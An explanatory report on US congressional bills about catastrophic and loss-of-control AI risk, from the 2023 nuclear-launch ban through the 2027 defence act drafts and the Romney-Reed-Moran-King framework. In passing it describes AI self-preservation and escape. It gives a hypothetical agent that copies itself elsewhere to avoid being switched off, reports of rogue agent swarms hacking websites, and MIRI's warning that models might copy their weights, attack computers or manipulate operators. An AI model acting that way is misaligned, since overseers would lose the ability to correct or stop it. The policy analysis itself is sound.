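# Members of Congress and catastrophic or loss-of-control AI risk

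## Extreme AI risk and how Congress can act on it

Since 2023, a small number of US senators and representatives have written bills on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the danger that it could cause mass deaths or damage on a national scale. Each bill sets its own threshold for what counts as catastrophic. The first would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Later ones would require safety tests, let officials order a shutdown, license developers or ban the most powerful systems. Democrats, Republicans and independents have all backed such bills. However, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that September, after a round of dire warnings from the AI industry, that no bill yet had a critical mass of backers.

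### Misuse and loss of control

An AI system could contribute to a catastrophe in two different ways, and the bills divide by which one they address. Misuse risk is the danger that a system does what its user wants and the user wants to cause great harm, for example with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. A terrorist with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot how to get past a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, and the chatbot might give a good answer.

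Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developer or operator did not intend and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This can happen without anyone wanting harm. For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a program that acts on computers by itself, to keep an online service running whatever happens. When staff later try to switch the agent off, they might find that it has copied itself to machines elsewhere because it could not keep the service running if it were off.

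Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI, told senators in July 2023 that severe harm could come intentionally, from malicious actors, or unintentionally, from a system whose strategies conflict with human values (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Researchers still sort the risks this way. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Its 2026 edition lists malicious use separately from possible loss of control, which it places under malfunctions (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

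The senators heard different kinds of evidence about misuse and loss of control. On misuse, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a six-month study with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found in textbooks or through search engines. The AI tools of 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably", and Amodei expected that in two to three years they might supply all of it. Anthropic had not published the tests from which it extrapolated, but the forecast was based on its staff's measurements. The case for loss of control was more theoretical. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the core difficulty the King Midas problem, in which people give a machine the wrong objective and it pursues exactly that objective. Russell thought the problem was worse with large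 language models, the technology behind chatbots, because developers do not even know what objectives a model has learned from imitating human writing.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, rejected the second worry outright that September. He called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction, not reality" in the third hearing of the series, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). He argued that people will always decide how much power to give software, because its training, its inputs and the form of its output limit it. The weak point is the word "always", because people who have given a system broad permissions may not be able to take them back in time. At the same hearing, Microsoft president Brad Smith asked for safety brakes, similar to a home's circuit breakers, on any AI that runs critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. Dally's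 position has since become harder to hold. By September 2026, two senators had written a letter citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites, as *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported.

The distinction matters to legislators because misuse and loss of control have different remedies. Against misuse, a law can limit who gets access to a system, require it to refuse dangerous requests, or make developers guard it against theft. Those measures do little about a system that escapes its operators' control. For that case, Russell proposed a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. Testing before release helps with both dangers, and Amodei, Bengio and Russell all asked for it in some form. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, makes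 both dangers harder to manage. Others can then retune the model cheaply for their own purposes, as Bengio pointed out, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Most of the bills target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A statute needs a test to distinguish these from the thousands of ordinary models, and drafters usually base it on the computing power used in training, the cost of training or the developer's revenue.

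Training consists of arithmetic on an enormous scale. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts billions of numbers slightly, then repeats the process. A compute threshold is a number of such arithmetic operations above which a model falls under a rule. A common figure in American proposals is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. To see what that means in practice, take a developer with 50,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

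- All the chips together: 50,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second.
- Time to reach the threshold: 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds.
- In days, at 86,400 seconds each: about 58.

With twice as many chips, the developer would cross the threshold in 29 days. A university laboratory with 500 chips would need almost 16 years, so a threshold of this size excludes small developers without an explicit exemption.

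Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But it measures how much computation went into training rather than how dangerous the model is. Bengio told the senators that a system's raw intellectual power depends on the quality of its algorithms as well as the scale of its computing and data. A developer with better algorithms can therefore build a more dangerous model while staying below the threshold. Chips also get faster and cheaper, so a threshold that covers only the leading companies in one year may cover many more a few years later.

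Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a different trigger at the first hearing in the series, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He called for licensing and testing of models above "a threshold of capabilities". The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators who studied AI in 2023, also preferred capabilities in the conclusions they published in May 2024. But someone has to test a model to learn its capabilities, and Amodei warned that the science of testing was in its infancy and that developers could not easily find every bad behaviour before releasing a model widely. The four senators wrote that where tests could not yet measure capabilities directly, committees should explore "proxy metrics" for the interim. Compute is best used as such a proxy, to decide which models to examine closely, with tests to decide what happens next.

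### How a bill moves through Congress

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. That member is its sponsor, and others in the same chamber can add their names as cosponsors, according to NAEYC's *The Federal Legislative Process, or How a Bill Becomes a Law*. A senator cannot cosponsor a House bill, so a proposal with supporters in both chambers usually exists as two matching bills. Some members first publish a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. A draft has no bill number, and no committee can act on it. Introducing a bill takes a member very little effort, so its existence is weak evidence that Congress is about to act.

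The chamber then normally refers the bill to one or more committees, whose members have most of the expertise on their subject and usually lead in developing legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office. A committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. Most bills never get that far. Those that do depend on party leaders, who plan what each chamber will debate. The majority's leaders have more power over the agenda in the House than in the Senate. When Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September 2026 that the House would not act on AI before its election recess, as Solender reported, sponsors of AI bills could do little about it.

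The main obstacle in the Senate is the need for 60 votes. Senators may debate a bill at length, and a simple majority cannot make them stop. Ending a filibuster usually takes three-fifths of all senators, and even then debate can continue for another 30 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service. Opponents often need only threaten a filibuster. The majority leader may then leave the bill off the schedule, or its supporters may accept changes they dislike to save it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. A party with fewer than 60 seats therefore cannot pass most laws alone, so a sponsor who wants a bill to become law has to find supporters in the other party.

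After both chambers pass the same text, the president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Many bills don't follow this order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). For AI proposals, the most important alternative is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach their own measures to it. An attached measure is voted on as part of the act and doesn't need 60 votes of its own. Congress has included AI provisions before. The act for fiscal year 2020 had a section on careers in digital engineering, including AI, which the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group cited. The route suits modest provisions with some link to defence. Negotiators from the two chambers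 settle the final text, and they can drop anything that endangers the act's passage.

Almost every AI bill raises the question of preemption, which is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Companies generally want a single national rule. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, said in 2023 that if Missouri and California had different rules, a company might have to train an expensive model separately for each. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption because a weak federal law could displace stronger state ones, Roll Call reported. The alternative is a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force but gives companies less of the uniformity they want.

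Finally, bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, which falls on 3 January of an odd-numbered year. A bill remains pending through recesses until the last session adjourns for good, according to the Congressional Research Service. After that, a member must reintroduce it, even if a committee had approved it, as Senator Bingaman's office explained in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010). The last chance to pass a bill is the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the new Congress in January. Members who are retiring or have lost their seats still vote in it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2018* (2020). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill introduced in 2025 or 2026 that has not become law by then will have to start again.

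### How the subject reached Congress in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law began a series of hearings on AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

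Extreme risk came up almost by accident that day. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman then told the senators that the industry might cause significant harm to the world and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Much of the questioning in the first rounds concerned elections, copyright, local news and the liability of technology companies.

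The witnesses were nonetheless open to regulation. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants and asked whether an agency should license it. Altman and Marcus said it should. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want a new agency and argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

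The emphasis had changed by the second hearing, on 25 July, when Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified. Blumenthal now spoke of engineered viruses, a system built to resist being turned off, and an AI that starts a nuclear war over an attack that never happened. Hawley was concerned about workers, children, consumers and national security, and above all about two or three corporations controlling AI and acting as governments unto themselves. Although their greatest fears differed, both senators supported strong oversight, and before the third hearing, on 12 September, they published a joint framework for licensing high-risk AI development.

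Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, formed a working group with the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana and the Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. They arranged three briefings for senators that summer, one of them classified, followed by nine AI Insight Forums. More than 150 experts took part in the private forums, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*.

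The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Schumer asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen, and whether it could surpass the smartest humans (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable systems and that the regulatory methods of the past fifty years would not be enough (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, took the opposite side and called the claim that AI developers are playing God misleading (Omaar 2023, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*). Young told reporters that it would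 be easy to sort every risk into "doomsday level" or not (Washington Examiner, *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*). Schumer said in closing that research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, was key to reducing existential risk, and that the federal government had a part in it (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*).

The working group published its 31-page roadmap in May 2024. The senators recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year. They were much less definite about the gravest risks. They asked committees to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release, to define artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people in every area, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. They proposed no comprehensive AI law, as *Bipartisan Senate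 AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024) noted. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reported that critics objected to the lack of detail and the focus on innovation. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found little enthusiasm outside industry. The House set up its own AI task force that year. Drafting binding rules on catastrophic risk was still left to individual members, some of whom had started before the first forum met.

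## The 2023 bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons

On 26 April 2023, just under three weeks before Altman testified, three House members introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which aimed to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war. They were Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the same text in the Senate on 1 May. Lieu later wrote a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, and Beyer wrote a 2026 draft for a federal AI regulator. The 2023 bill was much narrower, since it dealt only with what the government may do with its own weapons and placed no duties on AI companies.

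### What the text would do

Much of the U.S. Senate's five-page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* consists of findings, in which Congress explains why it is acting. Findings have no legal force, and most of these record commitments the government had already made. The most important quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, which commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Another cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which wanted the country to affirm publicly that only people can authorise nuclear use and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The rest concern the laws of war, a human rights argument that robots lack compassion,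 and the effects of a large nuclear war, including millions of deaths and failed harvests.

A "sense of Congress", which is a formal but nonbinding opinion, follows the findings. Its second clause says that any decision to launch a nuclear weapon "should not be made by artificial intelligence".

Only section 4 would bind the government. It forbids federal agencies to obligate or spend money, in any fiscal year, to use an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control for two purposes. One is to launch a nuclear weapon. The other is to select or engage targets for such a launch. Two definitions decide how far this reaches:

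- **Autonomous weapons system** has the meaning in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The findings quote it as a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- **Meaningful human control** means that people control which targets the system selects and engages, and also when, where and how it operates. Control over the targets alone would not be enough.

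The first definition uses the directive as it stands on the day the bill becomes law, so the Pentagon could not narrow the ban later by rewriting its directive.

Congress can try to stop a missile launch by banning spending on it, and such bans are among its strongest powers over the executive. Under the Constitution, the government can take money from the Treasury only when a law appropriates it, and Congress can attach conditions. To obligate money is to commit the government to pay, for example by signing a contract, and to expend it is to make the payment. Almost everything the military does costs money, if only for crews' salaries and the maintenance of computers and communication links, so a ban on spending for a purpose is in practice a ban on the purpose. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has barred them from spending risk discipline and, under the Antideficiency Act,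 prosecution.

The ban would constrain the Pentagon well before any launch, when its lawyers and budget officials refused to approve a war plan that relied on a forbidden system. The threat of punishment would matter little once missiles were in the air. The text restricts money "to use" such a system for a launch, so on a plain reading the Pentagon could still research, build and test one. A president might also claim that the constitutional role of commander in chief overrides the restriction, as presidents have argued about other limits on military spending.

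### Two test cases

Suppose the military connects an AI system to its warning satellites, radars and missiles. The system classifies a set of signals as an incoming attack, picks enemy silos as targets and fires before any officer has seen the data. This is an autonomous weapons system under the directive, because it selected and engaged targets without an operator. No person controlled the targets or the timing. The bill would forbid spending on its use either to choose targets or to launch the missiles.

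The case is harder if officers chose the targets years earlier and the AI system decides only when to fire. The system fails the test of meaningful human control because people do not control the timing. But a government lawyer could argue that a machine firing at a fixed list of targets does not "select" them, so it is not an autonomous weapons system and the ban does not apply. A drafter could have closed this gap by banning any launch without a human order, whatever the type of machine.

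The bill would have no effect if the AI system only advised. Suppose the system reads the same satellite and radar data and shows an officer a message that an attack is 94% likely. The officer passes the warning up the chain of command, and the president, with a few minutes to decide, orders a launch. The system can't engage a target, so it is not an autonomous weapons system, and a person chose the targets, time and manner of the attack. The bill would still have no effect if the warning was false and the president had no way to check it.

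The bill falls short of the policy it cites on early warning. The Nuclear Posture Review requires a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or executing the president's decision. An AI system that sent warnings straight to the president, with no analyst in between, would violate the policy but not the proposed law. Common Dreams (2023) reported that the bill would codify the policy, which was accurate for launching weapons but only partly accurate for the information used to decide whether to launch them.

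For the same reason, the clause on targets covers less than it appears to. Software that drafts a list of targets for human planners would probably fall outside the definition because it cannot fire anything, although a planner in a hurry might accept its list unchanged.

### Ken Buck and the other sponsors

Buck wanted people to have the final say over the most sensitive military decisions. He accepted that AI could be appropriate for national security, but called using it to deploy nuclear weapons "without a human chain of command and control" reckless and dangerous, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023). A conservative could support the bill on those grounds without accepting a new agency, a burden on business or any general theory of AI risk. Lieu described the danger more broadly, writing that AI had improved people's lives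 and "can also kill us".

Four other Republicans joined Buck in the House: Alexander Mooney of West Virginia, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Zachary Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York. LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists 26 House sponsors and cosponsors, including 21 Democrats. One of them, Greg Casar of Texas, later wrote the House bill to ban superintelligence. Markey's three Senate cosponsors were Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. No Republican senator joined, and the Senate sponsors came from the left of the Democratic caucus.

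House leaders referred the bill to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, and neither acted on it. Buck, the only Republican among the four lead sponsors, resigned from Congress in March 2024. Because Republicans controlled the House and its committees, he had been the person best placed to press a chairman for a hearing. The bill had expired by the time the next Congress met in January 2025. Mooney and Molinaro had also left by then, so only two of the bill's original five Republican supporters remained.

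### Why put an existing policy into law?

The Pentagon already required a human in the loop, so critics could easily object that the bill would change nothing. Supporters did not dispute that the requirement existed. The Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, endorsed the bill as a way of "codifying existing Department of Defense policy".

The sponsors answered that a policy can change without Congress. Their press release, which Framingham Source reprinted, described the bill as protection against "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions. A posture review is an executive document that a new administration can replace without a vote in Congress, while repealing a statute requires both chambers to pass another one. The sponsors only had to show that a later government might want to automate a launch, not that anyone in the Pentagon already did. Common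 Dreams also cited a survey in which 36% of AI experts worried that AI "could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", but that phrase describes the size of a disaster and is weak evidence that anyone would give a machine launch authority.

The sponsors' answer became stronger in 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. These disputes were mainly about other uses of AI, but they showed how quickly an administration can reopen rules that exist only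 as policy. They also made a statute more valuable, because a supplier that must accept every lawful use depends on the law to exclude the worst ones.

### The words that became law

Without waiting for the committees to act, Markey tried in 2023 to add the ban to the annual defence authorization act through an amendment based on the bill, Fox News reported. That attempt failed, but a much weaker version succeeded a year later.

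Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, has two parts. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces both in full in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The first part is a sense of Congress that is largely favourable to AI. In it, Congress describes opportunities to use AI to make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, plan more efficiently and model how ageing weapons work. Congress also urges "particular care" that AI does not put the country's most critical strategic assets at risk.

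The second part is a statement of policy. It declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it names three ways in which that could happen:

- through "the functionality of weapons systems";
- through "the validation of communications from command authorities", which covers checks that an order is genuine;
- through damage to "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the employment of nuclear weapons.

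These words are law, but they use the verb "should" to state a policy and do not forbid anything. The section cuts off no money, creates no penalty, gives no official a duty to check or report, and does not define "positive human actions". A future administration that automated part of the launch process would not break a prohibition, but it would contradict a policy Congress had enacted, which would be politically awkward and could count against the administration in a legal dispute.

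Several supporters described section 1638 as stronger than it is. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* said that it ensured human control over final authorisation. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, credited Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as its champions in Congress. CAIP's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* said it directed that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". The statement of policy contains neither "must" nor "meaningful human control". Encode had better grounds for calling it the first American law on AI in nuclear weapons systems, and for noting that it permits AI in early warning. An AI adviser like the one in the second test case is therefore compatible with section 1638, as it was with the 2023 bill.

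The provision also matched American diplomacy. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had endorsed human control over nuclear use at a meeting in Lima that November, according to Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). No written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described, so the agreement gives Congress little to put into law.

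*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Many were meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and others required it to write standards for its own use of AI. The provisions listed as most notable include a steering committee of senior officials on future AI, but no ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. Congress does write binding nuclear law when enough members want it. Every year since fiscal year 2017, it had barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, and the 2026 act moved that minimum into the permanent US Code, according to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

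### The ban returns in 2026

After the Anthropic dispute, several Democrats wrote new bills on military AI, whose bans on AI nuclear launches no longer worked by restricting funds. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the first on 17 March. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The ban covers AI in general, so it would apply whether or not a system counts as an autonomous weapons system. The bill also restricts autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The defence secretary could waive the limits on autonomous weapons, but not the nuclear ban, for up to a year at a time, after certifying that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system makes errors no more often than trained people.

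Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York went further on 2 June with a bill that would prohibit AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as launching them, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use Of Artificial* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) explained that the bill treats nuclear targeting as a "high-consequence decision", in which AI may support human judgment but not replace it. A named person would need documented authority over the system and a practical ability to override it. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other member had joined the bill when she announced it, and that her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence act.

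The version that advanced came from Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware, the top Democrat on the subcommittee for defence spending. Their bill of 8 June would bar AI from "making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Two days later the Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. Liang reported that the Republican majority had accepted most of the Coons and Reed language into the base text, the version from which the committee starts work. Slotkin had expected her own limits to appear there, and said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* that inclusion in the base text meant there was bipartisan agreement.

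The committee's draft forbids the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck sought such a ban in 2023, as Liang noted. Unlike section 1638, the draft would be a real prohibition, but its scope depends on the word "decision". If a president gives the order and an AI system carries it out, a person has made the decision, so the draft seems to allow it. Slotkin's ban on AI in the "execution" of a launch would not. If an AI system decides to attack and instructs an officer to turn the key, the committee's draft would forbid it, but Slotkin's ban might not, because a person executed the launch. A statute with both words would cover both cases. The committee also left out Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting, and with it the 2023 bill's provision on target selection.

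The House Armed Services Committee deferred more to the Pentagon, telling it to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but with fewer specific requirements. On 17 July, Beyer, Jacobs and a new Republican partner, Tom Barrett of Michigan, introduced a bill that would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For its first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets through a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That rule addresses the danger that people will approve whatever a machine recommends, which the 2023 bill did not address. It would not necessarily help with a false warning of attack, because it covers only targets.

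A motion to begin debate on the defence act was withdrawn on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's version, which contained the ban, had cleared only the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). For the ban to become law, negotiators would have to keep the Senate's language in the final text, and both chambers would have to pass that text before the present Congress ends in January.

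## The Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework and the bill that followed

On 16 April 2024, four senators proposed duties for the companies that build AI, which the nuclear-launch bill had not regulated. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. They wrote to the leaders of the Senate AI working group a month before it published its roadmap. Their letter (Senator Reed's office, 2024) ended with a two-page framework that would require developers of the most powerful models to obtain a federal licence before release. The bill they introduced that December did not require a licence, and it expired 15 days later.

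### Four senators and four threats

All four senators had relevant committee experience. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee. King was a senior member of that committee and chaired its subcommittee on strategic forces, which covers nuclear weapons. He also co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to write a national cyber strategy. Dozens of the commission's recommendations had become law, according to *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), from King's office. Moran sat on the Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills. Romney was the senior Republican on a Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats. Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired that subcommittee, later cosponsored the bill.

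The senators relied on a hearing that subcommittee held in September 2023. Jeff Alstott testified there that advanced models could contribute to extreme national security risks and that the government might lack the authority to respond. At a Senate hearing the same month, Romney said he was "in the camp of being more terrified about AI" than in the camp that expected it to make everything better, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

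The framework dealt with the danger that AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators acknowledged other risks, such as disinformation, fraud, bias and harm to elections and jobs, and offered their plan as an addition to laws on those problems. As evidence for singling out weapons, they had warnings from officials in the Defense, State and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Counterterrorism Center. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, RAND, Gryphon Scientific, MIT and Harvard had also found that some models could give answers useful to someone planning a biological or chemical attack.

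This research did not settle how much danger the models added. The senators conceded that a dedicated person, particularly one with training, could already find much of the information online. In one experiment they cited, a researcher got a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The first answers repeated widely available information, but further questions produced more precise estimates. The senators worried that a single tool would collect such scattered knowledge and make it available to people with no expertise. That was plausible, though nobody had measured the effect well. Their plan applied only to models that companies had yet to build, so it did not depend on how much danger the chatbots of 2024 added.

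The senators did not explain why they omitted loss of control. One likely reason is that existing federal agencies already employed specialists in the four threats, which involved germs, chemicals, nuclear material and hacking. A senator who thought runaway AI far-fetched could also support a plan to keep weapons from terrorists. Romney presented the plan as a way to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Senator Reed's office.

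### What the framework would have required

The framework covered models that met two conditions. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the senators took from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The model also had to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The framework would not have covered a protein-design model trained with 10^25 operations, however dangerous its designs, because its training fell below the threshold.

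The duties followed a model through three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing for AI would report big purchases and heavy use to the overseer. They would also have to vet their customers, especially foreign ones.
- **Development.** Developers would notify the overseer before starting a training run. They would have to build in safeguards against the four threats and meet cybersecurity standards, so that nobody could steal or leak the model.
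- **Deployment.** Before releasing a model, its developer would have to put it through an evaluation and obtain a licence. The evaluation could consider only whether the safeguards against the four threats were good enough.

The licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might get one for open release, which lets anyone download its weights. A riskier model might go only to vetted customers, or to the public in some limited form. The overseer could then let vaccine laboratories use a model that would help them but was too dangerous to release more widely.

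Suppose a developer needs 58 days to reach 10^26 operations with 50,000 chips. The chip seller would have reported the purchase, possibly months before training. The developer would then have notified the overseer before training began, giving officials nearly two months to prepare their evaluation. Officials could not have stopped the run, because the framework gave them no power over training beyond the notice and the safeguards. Their main leverage would have come at the end, when the developer needed the licence.

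The senators left open who the overseer should be and listed four options:

- a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, known as CFIUS, in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies;
- the Commerce Department, which already had a standards institute, NIST, and a bureau for export controls;
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets;
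- a new agency, on the grounds that the risks of frontier models did not fit any existing one.

Whichever body they chose, Congress would staff it with AI scientists and with weapons specialists on loan from other agencies. The body would also have to report to Congress on new and unforeseen risks. This reporting requirement was the only part of the plan that might have covered loss of control, and it did not require any safeguards.

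### The case that misuse was only half the problem

The senators asked for comments by 17 May 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), whose chief executive had spoken at the "doomsday" forum in December, sent a five-page response on the day of the deadline. Its technical governance team called the framework "an excellent first step" and praised the senators' wish for international coordination. The team's main objection was that a powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well.

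The institute's response described this as risk from model autonomy. Its example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023, something Microsoft had neither intended nor expected. The threats did little harm, but the institute argued that developers understand too little about how their models work to predict reliably what they will do in new situations. It therefore expected similar failures to do more damage once models became more capable and acted with less supervision. It said a model might then launch a cyberattack to gain resources, copy its own weights to another computer, or manipulate the people operating it.

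A rude chatbot is weak evidence that a later model would do any of those things. The response's better evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test for them. The framework therefore left out a danger that two of the companies it would regulate took seriously enough to monitor voluntarily.

Including loss of control would have required changes to testing and security requirements as well as a fifth item on the list of threats. Harm from misuse usually begins when outsiders get access to a model, so a test just before release is reasonably well timed. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes can do so during training, or while staff use it inside the company. The institute therefore wanted tests throughout development. It also wanted security standards that would prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen. The defences overlap at first, since both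 involve stopping the weights from leaving the company, but the institute warned that specialised defences take time and money to build.

Its other recommendations applied to misuse too. It recommended that the law require outside audits of both safety and security, because developers "should not be responsible for grading their own homework". It also warned against relying on safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo it. An overseer deciding whether to license a model for open release should therefore assess the model as though it had no such training.

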